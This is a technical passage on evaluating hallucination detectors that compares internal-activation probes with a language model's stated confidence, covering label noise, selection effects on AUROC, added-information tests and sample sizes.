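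### Dropping, counting or separating the hedged answers

The treatment of hedged answers can determine whether the probe or the model's stated confidence performs better. In a hypothetical set of 200 answers, 140 are committed (100 true, 40 false) and 60 are hedged (20 true, 40 false). The model states 95% confidence in every committed answer and 40% in every hedged one. The probe ranks false answers above true ones with an AUROC of 0.75, and its scores do not depend on hedging.

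| Treatment of hedged answers | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Grade them by truth alone | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Count all of them as errors | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Dropping hedged answers favours the probe, because it removes the errors that the model marked as doubtful. That restriction is right for studying confident hallucinations, but the result doesn't apply to all of the model's answers. Counting every hedged answer as an error favours stated confidence, because the label then partly records whether the model hedged, which is almost the same thing that stated confidence measures.

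Keeping the hedged answers as their own group loses the least information. In the example, the probe scores 0.75 in each group, against 0.50 for the model's stated confidence. The researchers would also report that hedging alone flagged half of the 80 errors, along with 20 true answers. Readers could then see both what the model's wording already revealed and what the probe adds.

Abstentions cause a similar problem. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, first separates correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions, then merges the abstentions with the correct answers. This is reasonable for a system that only has to flag false statements, since "I don't know" isn't one, but it probably favours the probe in a comparison of signals. Suppose the model abstains on 50 more questions, with a stated confidence of 40%, and the researchers grade everything else by truth alone.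 The AUROC of stated confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.54, because low confidence now often goes with a "correct" label. If a probe has learned to classify "I don't know" as safe, its AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 0.82 without the probe getting any better at finding errors. Counting abstentions as errors would have the opposite effect.

The AUROC should therefore exclude abstentions, with their number reported beside it. That number can be large. In Haas and colleagues' tests of models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 left 64.5% of the questions unattempted and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 1.1%. The two models were almost equally accurate on the questions they attempted (54% and 56%), but Gemini gave nearly three times as many correct answers overall.

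Some researchers use prompts that discourage the model from abstaining. For example, the prompt on Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes the task as a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. This produces more answers to grade, but it also turns abstentions into unhedged guesses. An unhedged answer is then poor evidence that the model was sure, so researchers would need its stated confidence before calling an error confident.

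### Grading by program

A program can grade answers reliably if researchers decide the facts before they write the documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, fills a database with invented entities and facts, then uses templates to generate documents from it. Some questions ask about entities that do not appear in the documents, so any specific answer is false. Across 35 open models, the lowest rate of invented answers was 1.19% with 32,000 tokens of documents. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested exceeded 10%.

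This removes the judge and its mistakes. However, it tests whether a supplied text about an artificial world supports a claim, so it can't label what a model recalls about a real chemist.

### Grading against reference answers

Answers about facts in the world are usually labelled by comparing them with a short reference answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if two people had independently reached the same answer. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, the automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong. Fifteen of those were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the third person's. The other 28 came from problems with the questions or reference answers, such as reputable sources that gave different dates, so the benchmark's error rate is about 3%. Wei and colleagues also read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

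Numerical answers need a stated tolerance. One SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. Under the original prompt, the grader marked 8,333 as incorrect. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365 to the reference answer, which made 8,333 correct.

Answers that say more than the reference are a bigger problem. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two criteria that graders often confuse. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains anything the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it counts as one only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false. If the reference is "1852" and the model correctly answers "1852, in Lyon", the answer is a hallucination under the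 first criterion but not the second.

Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, then measured how well automatic graders agreed with those labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With a prompt based on faithfulness to a reference, GPT-5.4 scored 0.31 on Llama-3-8B's answers and marked 110 of the 166 correct ones as hallucinations. With a prompt that distinguished missing information from false information, it scored 0.78. The prompt made less difference for Claude Opus 4.7, which went from 0.71 to 0.76. Researchers therefore can't assume that a capable grader will apply the criterion they intend.

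Deleting the extra details cut the share of correct answers marked as hallucinations from 52.9% to 23.2% under the faithfulness prompt, which supports this explanation. Measuring word overlap with the reference, as several detector papers from 2024 did, gave kappas between 0.35 and 0.47.

The two studies also treat false additions differently. Suppose a model is asked for a year and answers "1852, in Lyon", where the year is right but Lyon is wrong. Valjakka and colleagues label the answer a hallucination, while Haas and colleagues label it correct because they grade only the part that answers the question. Either rule is acceptable, but the detector has to match it. A probe that reads only the tokens of "1852" shouldn't be scored on whether Lyon is correct. Splitting the answer into claims and labelling each one avoids the problem.

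### Grading with web search

Long answers rarely have a reference answer to check them against. For their token-level probe, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, pick out factual details and label each as "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They discarded any detail they couldn't match to the original text, because Claude occasionally commented on things that weren't in the answer.

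They checked the labels in two ways. First, a person independently checked 50 items by searching the web and agreed with 84% of the labels. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. For a larger test, they had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and plant 904 factual errors in 100 of them. The annotator caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

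They counted claims labelled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. In their prompt, they told the annotator to use that label, rather than guess, for obscure claims it couldn't confirm. If the model correctly states where the chemist went to school, but no website mentions it, the claim will probably be counted as hallucinated. Some of the positive labels therefore mark claims that are poorly documented rather than false.

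*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses separate prompts for false claims and unsupported ones. One prompt covers responses that contradict real-world facts. It requires reliable evidence that the claim is false, so a claim that is only uncertain or hard to verify doesn't count. The other covers invented details, claims that no reliable source can substantiate, and disputed opinions presented as established fact.

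With some adaptation, these prompts can supply the "undecided" label. A claim is labelled false if the judge finds a contradiction, and undecided if the judge finds no contradiction but can't substantiate it. If neither prompt flags the claim, it still needs a supporting source before it is labelled true. An invented book or device would often end up undecided, because few sources state that something doesn't exist. It could be labelled false if it were missing from a complete record, such as a library's full catalogue of an author's works.

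These prompts shouldn't be relied on when the model has no search. Liu, Xue and colleagues gave their judges no outside evidence on factual questions. GPT-6 Sol, the most accurate judge of contradictions, missed 28% of them in a dataset of planted errors and raised false alarms on 12% of clean responses. In a dataset of errors that models made on their own, it missed 17% and raised false alarms on 48%.

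### How far to trust human labels

People make mistakes too, especially with long texts. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators agreed well on 300 short answers, with a kappa of 0.81. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators to compare answers with source documents, some tens of thousands of characters long. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six votes per sentence.

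Few studies can afford to have people label every answer at that price. It is cheaper to have them check a few hundred automatic labels and to estimate the error rates from that sample. Those rates show how far the measured AUROC may be from the true one.

### What random label errors do to AUROC

Let *A* be a detector's true AUROC, *a* the share of answers labelled false that are really true, and *b* the share of answers labelled true that are really false. Suppose the labelling errors are independent of the detector's score, so true answers labelled false have the same distribution of scores as true answers labelled true. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) uses the same model of label error, in which each labelled group is a mixture of the two real groups.

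AUROC compares pairs of answers, one labelled false and one labelled true. When some labels are wrong, a pair can be any of four kinds:

| What the pair really contains | Share of pairs | Chance that the detector agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| One false and one true, as labelled | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| Two true answers | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |
| Two false answers | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
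| One false and one true, with labels swapped | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A - 0.5)$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74. The 81% of pairs with both labels right contribute 0.648, the 18% with one wrong label contribute 0.09, and the 1% with both wrong contribute 0.002.

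Valjakka and colleagues' figures show that the choice of grading prompt can change a detector's measured AUROC. When GPT-5.4 graded Llama-3-8B's answers with the faithfulness prompt, *a* was 0.45 and *b* was 0.02. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.66 on those labels. With the factual-correctness prompt, *a* was 0.14 and *b* was 0.08, and the same detector would score 0.73.

The shares *a* and *b* are calculated within each label, as in *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020), so unlike a judge's false-alarm and miss rates, they depend on how common errors are. GPT-6 Sol's 12% false-alarm rate came from a dataset with 1,124 clean responses and 120 contradictions. On that dataset, GPT-6 Sol would flag about 135 clean responses and 86 contradictory ones, so around 61% of its "contradicted" labels would be wrong. With those labels, a true AUROC of 0.80 would come out at about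 0.61.

Independent errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so they can't reverse a ranking as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. With both at 0.1, true AUROCs of 0.85 for a probe and 0.75 for stated confidence become 0.78 and 0.70, so the probe still leads, but by less. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) uses a related result to train detectors on noisy labels.

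### A test on the web-search labels

By the same formula, even a perfect detector's measured score can't exceed 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2. Obeso and colleagues' planted errors suggest that their annotator misses 19.4% of false details and flags 15.8% of true ones. If half the details are false, *a* is 0.16, *b* is 0.19, and the ceiling is 0.82. This ceiling is lower when fewer details are false, for example 0.80 at 30%. Their best probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.90 on long answers, which is above both of these ceilings.

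But that calculation puts the ceiling too low. The annotator correctly labelled every planted error it picked out, and missed only those it didn't pick out. Obeso and colleagues score the probe only on details the annotator picked out, so the misses don't affect the AUROC. With *b* at zero, the ceiling is 0.93 if half the scored details are false and 0.87 if 30% are. If the errors are independent, a measured AUROC of 0.90 would require a true AUROC of about 0.97 in the first case and would be impossible in the second.

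So unless the probe is nearly perfect, either the planted errors are a poor guide to the real error rates or the label errors are correlated with the probe's scores. Obeso and colleagues suspect that rephrased Wikipedia text is easier to check than a model's ordinary answers. If so, the real labels are less accurate than those in the test, and the ceiling is lower still. But the test may exaggerate the false alarms. The annotator judged each detail in context, and changing the name in a sentence could make the unchanged date beside it wrong too. Flagging that date would count as a false alarm, although the annotator was right.

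The annotator's errors could plausibly correlate with the probe's scores because of the "Insufficient Information" rule. The work on known and unknown entities showed that probes respond partly to how familiar a model is with a subject, and obscure subjects are also the ones on which a web search finds nothing. A probe could therefore be marked correct for flagging a true claim about an obscure chemist that the annotator had wrongly labelled as hallucinated. Obeso and colleagues also trained the probe, but not the model's stated confidence, on labels from the same annotator, so the probe could have learned that annotator's labelling habits.

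When Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, the AUROC rose slightly for both probes tested, from 0.910 to 0.923 and from 0.933 to 0.941. The probes had therefore not just learned quirks of Claude 4 Sonnet, the original annotator. But both annotators would struggle to confirm the same obscure facts, so the check can't rule out errors they share.

### Label errors that follow a detector's score

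Correlated errors are more dangerous than independent ones because they can raise a detector's score and reverse a comparison. Suppose a probe has learned only to flag obscure subjects, and researchers test it on 200 answers:

| Subject | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 40 | 60 |
| Familiar | 80 | 20 |

The probe's true AUROC is 0.71. If the annotator can't confirm 20 of the true answers about obscure subjects and labels them false, the measured AUROC rises to 0.80. If the 20 errors had instead fallen at random among the true answers, it would have dropped to 0.67.

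Suppose stated confidence has an actual AUROC of 0.75 on these answers and, among the true answers, is no lower for obscure subjects than for familiar ones. The 20 labelling errors are then independent of its scores, and its measured AUROC is 0.70. This is 0.10 below the probe's measured AUROC, even though stated confidence is the better signal.

Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect in practice. They tested a detector that prompts a language model with a few examples, and it scored an F1 of 0.69 on carefully checked human labels. When they flipped 15% of the labels at random, the score fell to 0.61. When they replaced the human labels with ones from a language model using nearly the same prompt, it rose to 0.93, although about 25% of those labels were wrong, because the detector and the labelling model were making the same mistakes. The same replacement raised the F1 of a detector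 based on a different, fine-tuned model only from 0.66 to 0.71. Training this second detector on noisy labels and testing it on clean ones lowered its F1 by only 0.02 to 0.03.

The shared cause can be answer length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that word-overlap grading favours short answers, while the probability of a whole answer tends to fall as it gets longer. A long correct answer is then likely both to be labelled "false" and to have a low probability, which makes the probability score seem better at finding errors than it is. A probe that responds to length would also seem better than it is.

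A modest number of wrong labels can change which method looks best. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people reviewed disputed labels for 240 answers from a public benchmark and corrected 28 of them. On the original labels, the judge model JEV was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 (87.5% to 86.7%) and better calibrated. On the corrected labels, GPT-6 was more accurate (98.3% to 95.8%) and better calibrated. One of the paper's authors settled the disputed cases, so the corrections may contain some bias.

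A random sample of answers can be used to estimate *a* and *b*, but it may contain few answers on which the probe and stated confidence disagree, and those answers decide the comparison. To look for correlated labelling errors, people should therefore also check the labels on a sample of answers that the probe rates as likely false but that have high stated confidence, and on a sample that the probe rates as likely true but that have low stated confidence. They should do this without seeing either score. If the "false" labels are wrong much more often in one of these two samples than in the other, labelling errors account for part of the measured lead.

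## Scoring the two signals on confident answers

Once every answer has a truth label and a stated confidence, researchers can sort the answers into a two-by-two grid. Take an invented set of 1,000 committed answers:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated confidence of 90 or more** | 480 | 120 |
| **Stated confidence below 90** | 160 | 240 |

The 120 confident false answers are the confident hallucinations. They make up 20% of the confident answers, a figure that someone who sees a rating of 95 can use to judge how far to trust it. They also make up a third of all the errors, which is the share that would get through a filter on low ratings. Liu, Xue and colleagues report this second kind of figure for their judge models, as the share of wrong verdicts given with a confidence of at least 0.9. Wang builds a similar grid for answers about company filings, but uses self-consistency instead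 of stated confidence.

The counts depend heavily on the cut-off for "confident". Ghosh and colleagues had models state their confidence as one of five labels, recalibrated it, and compared it with agreement among repeated answers, splitting both at 0.5. They found 90 answers with low stated confidence and high agreement, and 9 with high stated confidence and low agreement. The cut-off caused most of that imbalance, because the recalibrated confidence never rose above 0.5 in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. With a separate prompt, the models gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, mostly 90 or higher, so a cut-off of 50 would have counted most answers as confident. Researchers should therefore choose the cut-off before seeing any results, apply it to the number a user would see, and repeat the analysis with one or two other cut-offs.

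### What an average over all answers hides

Suppose the model used only five ratings for the 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 144 | 64 |
| 70 | 96 | 96 |
| 90 | 36 | 96 |
| 95 | 48 | 192 |
| 100 | 36 | 192 |

Stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.74 over all the answers. This is an average over all 360 × 640 = 230,400 pairs of one false and one true answer. Exactly half of these pairs contain a less confident false answer and a confident true one, and stated confidence orders all of those correctly. Only a quarter contain a confident false answer and a confident true one. The AUROC within that quarter is 0.57, which is the figure that matters to a user who already distrusts ratings of 50 and 70.

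Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a diagnostic model on many groups of patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Across 12 studies, the model predicted on average 1.02 times as many cases as doctors found. In a new population, however, that ratio could plausibly lie between 0.38 and 2.72.

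### Scoring the 600 confident answers

To get the 0.57, compare each confident false answer with all 480 confident true ones. A false answer rated 90 has a lower rating than 384 of them and ties with 96. Ties count half, so it scores 432 out of 480. A false answer rated 95 scores 192 + 96 = 288, and one rated 100 scores only the 96 from its ties. The AUROC is

$$\frac{36 \times 432 + 48 \times 288 + 36 \times 96}{120 \times 480} = \frac{32{,}832}{57{,}600} = 0.57$$

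Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain why counting pairs in this way gives the area under the curve. They also show that a coarse rating scale lowers the measured area slightly. A reader rated 109 brain scans in five steps from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and the ratings gave an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to them gave 0.911. Bunched ratings probably lower the AUROC of stated confidence in the same way. This loss affects users, who see only the bunched number.

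AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so it helps to compare the signals at one realistic false-alarm rate, the share of true answers that a signal flags. At a rate of 10%, each signal may flag 48 of the 480 true answers. Flagging every answer rated 90 would flag 96 of them, which is twice too many. The only way to reach 10% with stated confidence is to choose half of the answers rated 90 at random, which on average yields 48 true answers and 18 false ones. Suppose that a probe, at the same false-alarm rate, flags 72 false answers:

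| Signal | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Share of false answers caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 18 | 48 | 15% | 27% |
| Probe | 72 | 48 | 60% | 60% |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false. A reviewer who picked confident answers at random would get 20% precision, so a signal with 27% precision is hardly worth using, but one with 60% would save a lot of work.

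These figures don't determine the probe's AUROC. Suppose a probe catches 60% of false answers and passes 90% of true ones. Among pairs of one false and one true answer, it flags only the false answer in 54%, which it has ordered correctly, and only the true answer in 4%, which it has ordered wrongly. In the remaining 42% it flags both or neither, so the flags don't show which answer it scored higher. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.54 to 0.96. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the general formula for these limits. If the probe gave only a flag and no score, the 42% would all be ties and the AUROC would be 0.75. Studies should report both the AUROC and the share of errors caught at a stated false-alarm rate.

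### Why selection lowers the score of stated confidence

The probe catches 60% of the errors and stated confidence catches 15%, but part of that gap comes from how researchers select the answers. Keeping only those rated from 90 to 100 removes most of the variation in stated confidence, and a signal that barely varies can't rank answers well. If all the answers had the same rating, the AUROC of stated confidence would be 0.5.

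Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive how AUROC depends on variation. If a score follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ among true answers and among false ones, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma\beta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here β is the change in the log-odds that an answer is false for each one-unit move of the score towards "suspect", and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a score has an AUROC of 0.80 and β stays the same, halving σ lowers the AUROC to 0.66, and reducing σ to a quarter lowers it to 0.58. The AUROC falls because the scores differ less from one answer to the next, even though their relation to truth is unchanged. The formula is only approximate for a group cut off at a threshold, because its scores are no longer normally distributed.

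The effect appears in quite different fields. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) uses distance to the nearest geological fault to predict where gold deposits lie. Distance predicts gold very well over the whole map, with an AUROC of 0.89, but much less well among places that are all close to a fault. The AUROC is 0.79 within 20 km of a fault, 0.71 within 10 km, and 0.66 within 5 km.

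Selection can also make one of two equally good signals look much worse than the other. Suppose a probe and stated confidence each have an AUROC of 0.80 over all answers, and their scores are normally distributed and independent of each other among the true answers and among the false ones. If researchers keep only the answers whose stated confidence is above the median for true answers, the AUROC of stated confidence drops to 0.66, while the probe's stays at 0.80. If they select by high probe score instead, the two results are swapped.

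Even if stated confidence were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100, its AUROC would fall from 0.83 over all answers to 0.68 among those rated 90 or more.

Psychologists have long known about this. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it predicts the order of merit among the applicants who passed it. A medical school that admits only high scorers will find that scores predict little about its students, and may wrongly conclude that the exam is useless.

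The score on confident answers is still meaningful. In the example, ratings between 90 and 100 do little to help the user tell which answers are false, and the probe would find more of them. But this doesn't show that the activations contain better information about truth than stated confidence does. Comparing the probe's score in the confident group with 0.5 is more informative than comparing it with the score of stated confidence, and a placebo baseline, such as a probe on an untrained network, is better still.

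### Choosing the confident group by another measure

One remedy is for researchers to select the confident answers without using the number they will later score. They could select by self-consistency, or they could ask the model for both a verbal confidence label and a 0-to-100 rating, select the answers it labels "almost certain", and score the ratings.

This weakens the effect of selection but doesn't remove it. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes direct restriction, where people select on the score itself, from indirect restriction, where they select on something related to it. Both kinds make a score look less useful than it is, and *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* adds that more severe restriction leads to greater understatement.

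How much variation the scored signal loses depends on its correlation *r* with the measure used to select. If selection leaves that measure with a fraction *u* of its original standard deviation, a signal with a linear relation to it keeps a fraction

$$\sqrt{1 - r^2(1-u^2)}$$

If selection halves the standard deviation of the score used to pick confident answers (*u* = 0.5), a signal that has a correlation of 0.9 with that score loses 37% of its own standard deviation, while one with a correlation of 0.5 loses 10%. Scores from two confidence prompts will usually correlate more with each other than either does with self-consistency. Selecting answers with a second confidence prompt will therefore usually reduce the spread of stated confidence more than selecting by self-consistency, which makes the comparison with the probe less fair.

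But a weaker correlation also changes which answers the researchers study. A model will repeat some answers eight times out of eight but state a confidence of only 60, which would already have warned a user who asked for a rating. Selecting by self-consistency also restricts other output-level scores, such as token probability, because they are related to it. Wang describes the fall in those scores among unanimous answers as expected.

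### Comparing the signals over all committed answers

Researchers can avoid selection by scoring both signals on every committed answer. They set each signal's threshold so that both flag the same share of true answers, then count the false answers each one flags. Setting both thresholds at the same number, such as a probability of 0.5, would be unfair because their scales may not be comparable.

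At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a detector can flag 64 of the 640 true answers in the invented set. Stated confidence reaches that rate by flagging exactly the answers rated 50, which catches 144 of the 360 false ones, or 40%. Suppose the probe flags the same 72 false and 48 true confident answers as before, plus 96 false and 16 true answers from the less confident group. It then catches 168 false answers, or 47%. The probe's lead over stated confidence is 7 percentage points, compared with 45 among the confident answers alone.

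A study should report both leads, which compare the same two signals. The larger one estimates how much a probe helps someone who looks only at answers with high confidence ratings. The smaller one better indicates which signal finds more errors overall.

Breaking the overall result down by cell needs care because it reintroduces selection. At this threshold, stated confidence catches none of the 120 confident errors, but it couldn't have caught any because it flags only answers rated 50. It catches 144 of the less confident errors, compared with the probe's 96. The two signals find largely different mistakes, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

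### Testing whether the probe adds information

An added-information test measures that directly. Researchers fit one predictor of errors that uses stated confidence, and a second that uses stated confidence and the probe's score. The gain is the difference between their AUROCs:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{confidence} + \text{probe}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{confidence})$$

A probe that only reproduced stated confidence would have a gain of about zero, even if its AUROC on its own were high. The first predictor can also include other signals that are easy to compute, such as token probabilities or answer length, and the gain then measures what the probe adds to all of them.

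Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran such tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model read a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and had to produce its catalogue identifier. An answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task was multiple choice. The predictor without the probe combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its surface form, its text, scores from generation and repeated sampling, and the prompt. Li and colleagues then added the score of a linear probe:

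| Task and model | Without probe | Probe alone | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains had 95% intervals above zero. The probe alone did better on the open-ended task than on multiple choice, but it added much less on the open-ended task. When Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of Qwen's open-ended probe from 0.944 to 0.978, the gain rose only from 0.002 to 0.004. A probe's high AUROC is therefore poor evidence that it adds much.

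We can learn little about stated confidence from these results. Only the open-ended predictor included it, as one of many inputs, and that task left almost no room for improvement because an invented identifier can be recognisable from its text. For Qwen, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The multiple-choice tests left more room for improvement, but their predictor didn't include stated confidence.

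The gain also depends on how good the first predictor is. In the multiple-choice tests, Llama usually explained its choice. When Li and colleagues added the full text of its response to the first predictor, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. When they left out the scores from generation and sampling, the gain rose, but only because the first predictor got worse, and the combined predictor was less accurate too. A badly fitted first predictor would also inflate the gain, so they checked that theirs was never more than 0.02 worse than any of its five parts alone.

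It is easy to leave question difficulty out of the first predictor. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. On 599 logic puzzles, adding the model's activations to the length and token probabilities of its reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.095. When Kirin added two simple measures of difficulty to the first predictor, the gain fell to 0.032, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098. On an older set of 680 puzzles, the gain fell only from 0.111 to 0.106. Part of the probe's gain may come from recognising hard puzzles, but the two sets give different estimates of how much.

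*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also found a gain from adding a probe's score to a predictor based on the text of a model's reasoning. The text-based predictor alone had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the probe alone.

The gain measured over all answers can be small even when the probe is very useful on confident ones, because most pairs include at least one less confident answer. Researchers can address this by comparing only answers with the same stated confidence. In the invented set, 240 answers have a rating of 95, and 48 of them are false. Stated confidence can't separate these answers, so the probe's AUROC within the group measures only what the probe adds. Researchers can do the same for the answers rated 90 and 100, then average the three results, weighted by the number of pairs. Kirin similarly held difficulty fixed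 by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe, which read only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs.

### Fitting the combined predictor

The combined predictor needs probe scores for its own training, and these must come from answers that the probe hasn't seen. Scores on the probe's own training answers look almost perfect, so a combined predictor that learned from them would trust the probe far too much and then do badly on new answers. Nested cross-validation avoids this. For 1,000 answers it could work as follows:

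1. Set aside 200 answers for testing and split the other 800 into four parts.
2. Train the probe on three parts and score the fourth. Repeat until every one of the 800 answers has a score from a probe that didn't train on it.
3. Fit the combined predictor on those scores and the stated confidence of the same answers.
4. Retrain the probe on all 800 answers, score the 200 test answers, and apply the combined predictor to them.
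5. Repeat with a different 200 set aside until every answer has been tested once.

Li and colleagues used five outer parts and three inner ones, and repeated the procedure three times. Settings such as the strength of regularisation have to be chosen using only the 800 training answers.

Related answers, such as those about the same document, should also stay in the same part of the data. One of Wang's datasets has 1,138 questions about 278 documents. Splitting the questions at random put questions about the same document in both the training and test data and raised AUROCs by up to 0.03, which is as large as some of the gains these tests are meant to detect.

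### Intervals and base rates

Researchers can use a paired bootstrap to put an interval around the difference between two signals' AUROCs. They draw questions at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original set, then compute both AUROCs on this new set and record the difference. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Wang used 2,000 repetitions, and Li and colleagues used 20,000.

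The resampling is paired because each new set supplies the answers for both signals. A set with many hard answers tends to lower both AUROCs, and part of that variation cancels in the difference. It doesn't cancel when each signal has its own interval, so the two intervals can overlap even when one signal is clearly better. If several answers share a question or a document, researchers should draw whole questions or documents. A model that misreads one table may get every question about it wrong, and treating those errors as independent would make the interval too narrow.

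Bootstrapping finished scores doesn't retrain the probe, so the interval leaves out variation from different training data. Repeating the cross-validation with different splits, as Li and colleagues did, shows some of that variation.

Another difficulty is that precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, depends on how common false answers are. The invented probe catches 60% of confident errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. If a fifth of the confident answers are false, as in the example, its precision is 60%. With equal numbers of true and false answers, its precision would be 86%, and with only 5% false, it would be 24%.

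AUROC doesn't depend on the share of answers that are false, so researchers often save money by testing all the false answers and only some of the true ones. To estimate precision correctly, they have to weight each true answer by the inverse of its chance of being included. Wang did this. False answers made up 45% of the confident answers tested for Qwen3-8B, but only about 23% of all the confident answers the model gave.

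A precision-recall curve shows the precision at each share of errors caught. With random flagging, the area under this curve roughly equals the share of false answers, whereas AUROC is about 0.5. *Resolving power* (2023) points out that correcting a mistake near the top of the ranking improves this area more than correcting one lower down, while AUROC rewards both equally. The area under the precision-recall curve is therefore probably the better summary for a reviewer who can check only the 50 most suspicious answers. It should still be reported with AUROC, because it can't be compared across datasets with different shares of false answers.

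### How many confident errors a study needs

Confident false answers are usually the scarcest cell that a comparison needs, and their number largely determines how precise the result can be. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error for an AUROC of *A*, measured on *n*<sub>F</sub> false and *n*<sub>T</sub> true answers:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_F-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_T-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_F\,n_T}}$$

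*Q*₁ is the chance that two random false answers both look more suspect than one random true answer. *Q*₂ is the chance that one false answer looks more suspect than two true ones. Common approximations are *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), which for an AUROC of 0.70 give 0.538 and 0.576. With 50 false and 250 true answers, the standard error is 0.044. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin:

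| Confident false answers | Confident true answers | 95% margin at AUROC 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | ±0.09 |
| 100 | 500 | ±0.06 |
| 500 | 2,500 | ±0.03 |

With 50 false answers, a measured 0.70 could come from anything between a weak detector at 0.61 and a fairly good one at 0.79. Adding true answers hardly helps, because even an unlimited number of them would leave a margin of ±0.08.

The formula is reliable enough for planning. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* uses forty sets of drug screening results to compare it with a method that uses every individual score. The two agreed closely, and the largest discrepancies came from sets with only 8 and 16 positive cases. A bootstrap is safer for the final analysis of stated confidence, since the formula assumes no tied scores.

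Riley and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 100 events for testing a medical prediction model, and the equivalent here would be 100 confident false answers. Studies of probes don't always have that many. On Wang's smaller dataset, each model gave between 44 and 74 such answers, and for two of the three models the interval for the probe's lead included zero. Kirin's first test had only about 19 wrong answers in the held-out data. The measured gain was 0.141, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.290, so the true gain could have been negligible or large.

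Showing that one signal beats another takes more data than roughly measuring either one. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference when the weaker test has an AUROC of 0.80. A difference of 0.10 requires between 36 and 142 cases in each class, and a difference of 0.02 requires between 909 and 3,709. The low figures are for continuous scores with a correlation of 0.8 between the tests, and the high figures are for scores that take only a few values, with a correlation of 0.3.

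Comparisons of probes with stated confidence are likely to fall near the high end. Stated confidence takes few values, and in Ghosh and colleagues' tests it was almost uncorrelated with the probe's scores, so pairing cancels little of the variation. AUROCs below 0.80 also vary more from sample to sample, which raises the numbers further.

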